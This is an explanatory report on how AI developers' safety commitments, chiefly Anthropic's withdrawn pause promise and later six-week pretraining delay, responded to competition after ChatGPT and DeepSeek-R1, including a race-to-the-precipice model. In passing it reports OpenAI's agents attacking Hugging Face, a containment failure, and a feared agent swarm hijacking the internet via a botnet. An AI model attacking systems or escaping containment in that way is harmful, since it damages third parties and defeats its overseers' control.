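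Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it is safe. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can make the argument. If several competitors are close but all have strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. If even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, neither condition applies and Anthropic may go ahead. Its board and the Trust would have to approve the Risk Report if the existence of other companies' models played a major part in the decision.

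That last situation is probably the most likely, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The duty to delay when ahead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and every week of delay makes the lead smaller.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind.

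### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments and competitors to act. Second, policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

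Karnofsky added that the old policy had created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold might have forced Anthropic to pause for years, which put pressure on the people assessing the risk to conclude that it had not. He thought a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a bad idea in most circumstances. If the evidence of danger was unclear, others would probably think the company was raising a false alarm.

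An episode earlier that month fits his description of the pressure. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a full safety argument for any model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do so, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The company had good reason to think the old test worked badly, but it dropped the rule just as the rule was about to become demanding.

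Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the revision to a dispute with the Pentagon, which was pressing the company over military use of its models. Despite the suggestive timing, the dispute was probably not the main cause, because Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. Engadget also quoted Chris Painter, the director of METR, who liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company justifies one small increase in danger after another.

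Many critics cared more about the broken promise than about the new rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

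The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected similar evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger pointed to the promise "in big bold font on the second page". He has since said that he was defending the clarity of the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them.

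Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he had never expected a voluntary pause to be one of its main results. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". It is hard to blame readers for misunderstanding, given how the company described the policy. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause only if its competitors did, but it wrote nearly the opposite.

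Few of the critics thought that Anthropic should have kept the old rule simply because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred that Anthropic admit in advance that it wouldn't keep the rule rather than silently break it later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic's alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and use the exception for rivals when the time came. An honest withdrawal with new reports seemed better to them than either.

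They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and defends the release will attract less attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also thought that a company that blamed a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

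When Anthropic repealed its promise to pause, it announced the change, explained it in detail and published a new text that anyone could compare with the old one. In version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, so the addition did not replace the promise.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds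 of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for training to stop. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could learn much more from current models. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

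His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules make this difficult.
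3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The idea comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. An ordinary tester sees the model a company chooses to hand over, but an embedded evaluator could also notice that the company had skipped a test or ignored a warning during training, which outsiders seldom hear about.

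The other leading companies responded within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

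These statements endorsed a direction, but none of the three Berkowitz quotes contains a date or a measure. David Sacks, who thought slowing down would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies.

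Amodei had partly anticipated the objection about China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit allows a modest slowdown, but it means the second step can't provide an extra year or two unless the lead is at least that long or China also slows down.

### The delay of November 2026

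On 30 November Amodei reported that Anthropic had taken the first step and gone beyond it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already adopted several measures voluntarily as first steps towards these principles:

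- It delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research to build more capable ones.
- It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to safety projects.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says that customers can keep using the models already on sale. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and more secure weights than it could yet provide. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

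This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. But the company was now using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1. Amodei described the decision as proactive, and the duty to delay when clearly ahead would hardly have applied in such a close race. The decision also seems to depart from Karnofsky's argument in February that Anthropic should not generally slow down alone, although he had been thinking of a pause that might last years.

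In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week pause could use up almost half of that lead.

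These percentages are upper limits on what Anthropic gave up. A company loses the full six weeks only if its rivals keep going and it makes no useful progress in the meantime. Anthropic can still improve the models it has already pretrained, and better security and alignment may save time later.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law, which would last 60 to 90 days. It is meant to interrupt a cycle in which each model immediately helps to build a better one. Two weeks allow some extra tests, but they would slow the cycle noticeably only if new models were arriving every few weeks or months.

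### Whether the measures are enough

Critics can argue that the six-week delay is short by Amodei's own standard. He had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is 12% of one year and 6% of two. METR had also found that Anthropic was advancing twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, Anthropic could lose six weeks completely and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. The measures therefore slow a company that is moving much faster than it was when it still had a duty to pause.

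Anthropic can also reverse all of these measures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as experimental, and Amodei only hopes to formalise the measures over time. Anthropic itself decides in January whether its safeguards are good enough, just as it decided in May 2025 which insiders its security had to stop.

A third complaint is that the delay serves Anthropic's interests. It supports a campaign for laws that would also bind competitors, as Sacks suspected in September. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the delay would end around when the new Congress met. Neither had evidence that the delay was a pretence, but outsiders can't easily rule that out because they don't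 know what Anthropic had planned for November.

Mowshowitz objected to the whole strategy. Amodei believes that a leading company with good practices pushes others to improve theirs, in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He did support two of Amodei's main requests, that Congress leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they negligently cause. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be unlikely to make these requests, so they weaken the charge of regulatory capture.

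Anthropic's defenders point out that it made other sacrifices besides the delay. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post, cited the researchers it had moved to safety work. He also thought it was consistent for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down, slow down a little itself, and refuse to stop alone, if it believes it would build powerful AI more safely than its rivals. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

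The public announcement also makes it riskier to fake a delay. Many employees would know if pretraining had secretly begun, and one of them might tell the press. The embedded evaluators could also check, if their access covers training schedules and they are free to publish what they find. They are the best way to address the suspicion that the delay is only for show, though they can't make it longer.

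Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not match Anthropic's delay, according to Lotz's account of the essay, though OpenAI had stopped its most advanced training for part of September after a containment failure. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused "for an extended period" at significant cost. Six weeks is short by that standard, and a stronger test will come if the safeguards are still not ready in January.

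## How much of the change the two shocks explain

There is good evidence that ChatGPT's release led Google to loosen its safety reviews within weeks. The influence of DeepSeek-R1 is harder to establish. R1 gave companies and politicians a new argument for speed and lighter rules, but they had already planned or requested many of the changes they used it to defend.

### A model of a race to build AI

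The idea that competition weakens safety is older than ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety.
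3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.
5. Every team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose.

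Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than d/e. The leader chooses d/e, or total safety if d/e is more than 1.

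If e is 1 and the gap is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the gap is 0.3, the risk is 70%. R1 persuaded many people that the gap between American and Chinese companies was smaller than they had thought. In this model, a leader who learns that the gap is smaller has a reason to take less care.

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. For two teams, with e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know its position gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, may gain more. With full knowledge, adding a third team raises the risk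 from 42% to 53%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it from 42% to 23%.

The result has exceptions. News of a large lead would make the leader more careful, and when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. The result seems to count against promises to publish what models can do, such as those made at the White House in 2023. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

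The model leaves out laws, customers and public promises. Its teams race only once and don't revise their view of how dangerous AI is during the race. The model explains how a rival's advance could weaken safety, but determining whether R1 did so requires evidence from early 2025.

### What leaders said about R1

On the night of 27 January 2025, Sam Altman called R1 "impressive" and promised to bring some launches forward, writing "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its existing research plans, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, R1 affected the date of a launch more than the company's direction. OpenAI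 did rush its tests of o3, but it had also rushed its tests of GPT-4o eight months before R1.

Donald Trump made his "wake-up call" remark the same evening, in *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). He wanted American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". Just before the remark, he had boasted that he revoked Joe Biden's AI rules the previous week, so he was not presenting deregulation as a response to DeepSeek. He also said that, if the reports were true, the Chinese company's cheaper method was "a positive" because American companies could copy it and spend less.

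In January 2025, R1 could still have led to more government intervention. Meyer (2025) thought R1 had surprised the administration, and it was not obvious how officials would react. Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, reported that lawmakers and technology companies were calling for stronger chip export controls, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal standards. The firm wondered whether the administration would keep to its expected hands-off approach or become more involved.

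Dario Amodei argued only for chip controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's base model, V3, was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year, a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost, so a cost one eighth of theirs would have been normal. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, and that R1 was less innovative than V3. Anthropic had noticed V3 a month earlier.

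Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a competitor. But if his account is right, Anthropic learned little about the gap from R1, and so had little new reason to change its safety rules. He wanted to keep China from getting the millions of chips he thought it would need to build AI smarter than almost all humans, and did not ask for lighter safety rules. He had already argued for stricter chip controls a few weeks before R1. In the race model, such controls widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, which lets the leader take more care, though they may also increase enmity. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, Amodei also discussed how readily DeepSeek's model provided information about biological weapons, so he regarded the company as a safety problem as well as a rival.

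OpenAI asked for lighter rules in its submission to the White House on 13 March. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". He proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state laws on the security of frontier models. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and for continued controls on chips.

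Most of the submission repeated what OpenAI had said before R1. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), published on 13 January, a week before R1, called AI "a race America can and must win". It proposed the same exchange, in which companies that worked with the government on testing would be exempt from state rules on the same risks. Lehane acknowledged in March that his proposals came from this document, with an update on copyright. R1 gave OpenAI a better argument for a request it had already made, so the submission is weak evidence that R1 changed what the company wanted.

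The timing of the submission also had nothing to do with R1. The White House science office had asked the public for ideas in February, according to Just Security, and other companies also responded. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that Google, too, asked for less regulation.

That consultation led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supported speed, lighter rules and chip controls. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance". According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), federal agencies should remove rules that hinder AI and consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome laws. They should also find out where exported chips end up, test frontier models for national security risks, and fund research on understanding and controlling AI.

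The plan's recommendations do not name DeepSeek. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, so its general aim was not a reaction to the crash. R1 probably had more influence on some of the details. The plan encourages American open-weight models because they could become global standards, and has officials check Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links these checks to the growing popularity of Chinese models.

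The five statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Speed | Lighter rules | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post, 27 January | Yes | No | No |
| Trump's speech, 27 January | Yes | Yes, but as a policy already under way | No |
| Amodei's essay, January | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's submission, March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five asks companies to test their models less thoroughly, so these statements can lead to a weaker safety framework only indirectly. A company that moves up a release has less time for tests, and a company that expects no federal penalties risks less by weakening its own rules.

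### Other explanations for the retreat

The change of government explains some events much better than R1 does. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order the summer before R1's release, and the new administration wanted its testing institute to support American industry. Europe is a rough comparison, because European companies also faced DeepSeek but the EU had no new president. The EU's rules for new frontier models took effect on schedule in August 2025, while the US had dropped its reporting requirement. This suggests politics mattered more than R1 for government rules, though the US was also pressing Europe to regulate less.

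Politics is a poorer explanation for what happened inside companies before the election. OpenAI's safety researchers were already complaining about a lack of computing power in May 2024, when Biden was president. Commercial pressure explains this better, and it did not depend on China. Investors had put enormous sums into companies that needed to sell new products. On 21 January, before most people had heard of R1, Trump celebrated new investment at "levels that nobody has really ever seen before" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025).

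Cheaper training does not relieve this pressure. Amodei explained that when companies find a more efficient method, they spend the savings on training smarter models. American companies also faced pressure from each other. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 because of competition from Google.

Some companies had technical reasons to change their rules. OpenAI had found a flaw in how it tested models after adding safeguards, and Anthropic cited unclear test results, among other reasons, when it withdrew its promise to pause. But only concern about rivals explains why a company would add a competitor clause.

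Even so, such clauses predate R1. Anthropic gave itself more freedom to respond to careless competitors in October 2024, three months before R1's release, and France had planned most of the Paris summit's agenda by July 2024. R1 therefore could not have been the original cause of either, though it may have made people more determined to carry out their plans.

### Three checks on the main cases

It helps to compare the cases by asking whether the change came after the shock, whether the people who made it cited a rival, and whether similar commitments elsewhere changed too. The last question matters because a rival's breakthrough should affect other companies in the same position, while a change at only one company may have a cause specific to that company.

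| Change | After the shock? | Rival cited? | Similar commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google loosens its release reviews, from December 2022 | Yes, within weeks of ChatGPT | Implicitly, through the "code red" | Microsoft also hurried, but had begun earlier |
| Trump repeals Biden's order, January 2025 | Hours after R1, but promised months before | Not DeepSeek | The EU kept its rules for frontier models |
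| Google drops its weapons ban, February 2025 | Yes, 15 days after R1 | Global competition, but no company | Anthropic still insisted on limits for military use in 2026 |
| Paris summit gives safety a smaller place, February 2025 | Mostly planned before R1 | Dominant American companies | South Korea had already widened its summit |
| OpenAI loosens its release rules, April 2025 | Yes, 12 weeks after R1 | Other developers in general | Anthropic had widened its exception for rivals before R1 |
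| EU proposes delaying its high-risk rules, November 2025 | Yes, ten months after R1 | Mainly unfinished standards | Rules for frontier models kept their dates |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes, 13 months after R1 | Competitors in general | OpenAI, Google and Meta also weakened such promises |

Google's reviews of its AI products after ChatGPT are the clearest case of a shock weakening safety. The company changed its review policy within weeks, leaked recordings and slides show how managers pressed reviewers to approve products, and there was no change of government in Washington that could explain this instead. Google's decision to drop its weapons ban is the change most likely to be an effect of R1, because of its timing and because Google referred to competition. But Google had probably begun preparing that decision before the market fell in response to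 R1, and a new president had just taken office, which may also explain it.

Anthropic's promise to pause fits the last two checks well but fits the timing poorly. A company alarmed by R1 would be unlikely to wait 13 months to respond. During those months, Anthropic also applied costly new safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Competition clearly influenced its later decision, but the competitors included OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies, and Anthropic did not say how much each mattered.

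The table lists only changes that critics saw as a retreat, which makes the shocks look more damaging than they were. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks within weeks of R1. California passed SB 53 later that year, even though opponents of regulation could now point to a capable Chinese rival. These new commitments suggest that a rival's breakthrough does not reliably weaken them.

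### Why pledges followed ChatGPT

New safety pledges followed ChatGPT, while companies and governments weakened many existing ones after R1. This is partly because there was little to weaken in November 2022, whereas by January 2025 some commitments had begun to require expensive safeguards or delays.

The two releases also frightened people in different ways. ChatGPT, and GPT-4 soon afterwards, showed the public how capable AI had become, so people worried about the technology itself, which gives a government a reason to ask for safeguards. R1 was less capable than the best American models in several respects, and the alarm was mostly about who had built it and how cheaply. A government that fears losing a race has a reason to remove obstacles. The race model covers only this fear of losing, because its teams never revise their estimate of the danger.

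R1's Chinese origin probably made this worse. Google could lose customers to OpenAI without regarding OpenAI's success as a disaster, but Lehane described the contest with China as one between democracy and "autocratic, authoritarian AI". In the model, that means greater enmity (e). If the leader is ahead by 0.3, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts the safety level it chooses from 0.6 to 0.3.

The White House also responded differently to the two shocks. Biden's officials asked companies for pledges in 2023, whereas Trump's administration began by removing its predecessor's rules. A release like ChatGPT under Trump might have led to fewer promises, and one like R1 under Biden might have led to tighter chip controls and continued reporting duties.

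But the contrast is weaker than it looks. Google loosened its internal reviews soon after ChatGPT came out, months before it signed the White House pledges. A company could sign a general pledge and still rush a product, because most of the pledges were vague and had no penalties. New commitments also took about as long to appear after each shock. The White House pledges came nearly eight months after ChatGPT, and SB 53 came a little over eight months after R1.

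### What the evidence cannot separate

R1 and the change of president came in the same week, and no American frontier company experienced only one of them. Europe is an imperfect comparison, since its leading AI company, Mistral, was smaller and had never published a safety framework to weaken.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the later pressure came from China. When a company writes in 2026 that it can't hold back while its competitors continue, it may mean DeepSeek, another company in San Francisco, or both. R1 may also have made executives and officials assume for years afterwards that a Chinese company was close behind. The three checks would miss this slow effect because no single decision reveals it.

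It is also hard to judge companies' motives from the reasons they give in public. National competition is a more respectable reason for dropping a rule than revenue, so companies will probably cite it more often than it is their real reason. Internal records would help, as they did for Google's reviews in 2022. A draft of Google's new principles from before 20 January 2025 that already left out the weapons ban would nearly rule out R1 as the cause. If a draft from 27 January still contained the ban, R1 would be a much more likely cause.
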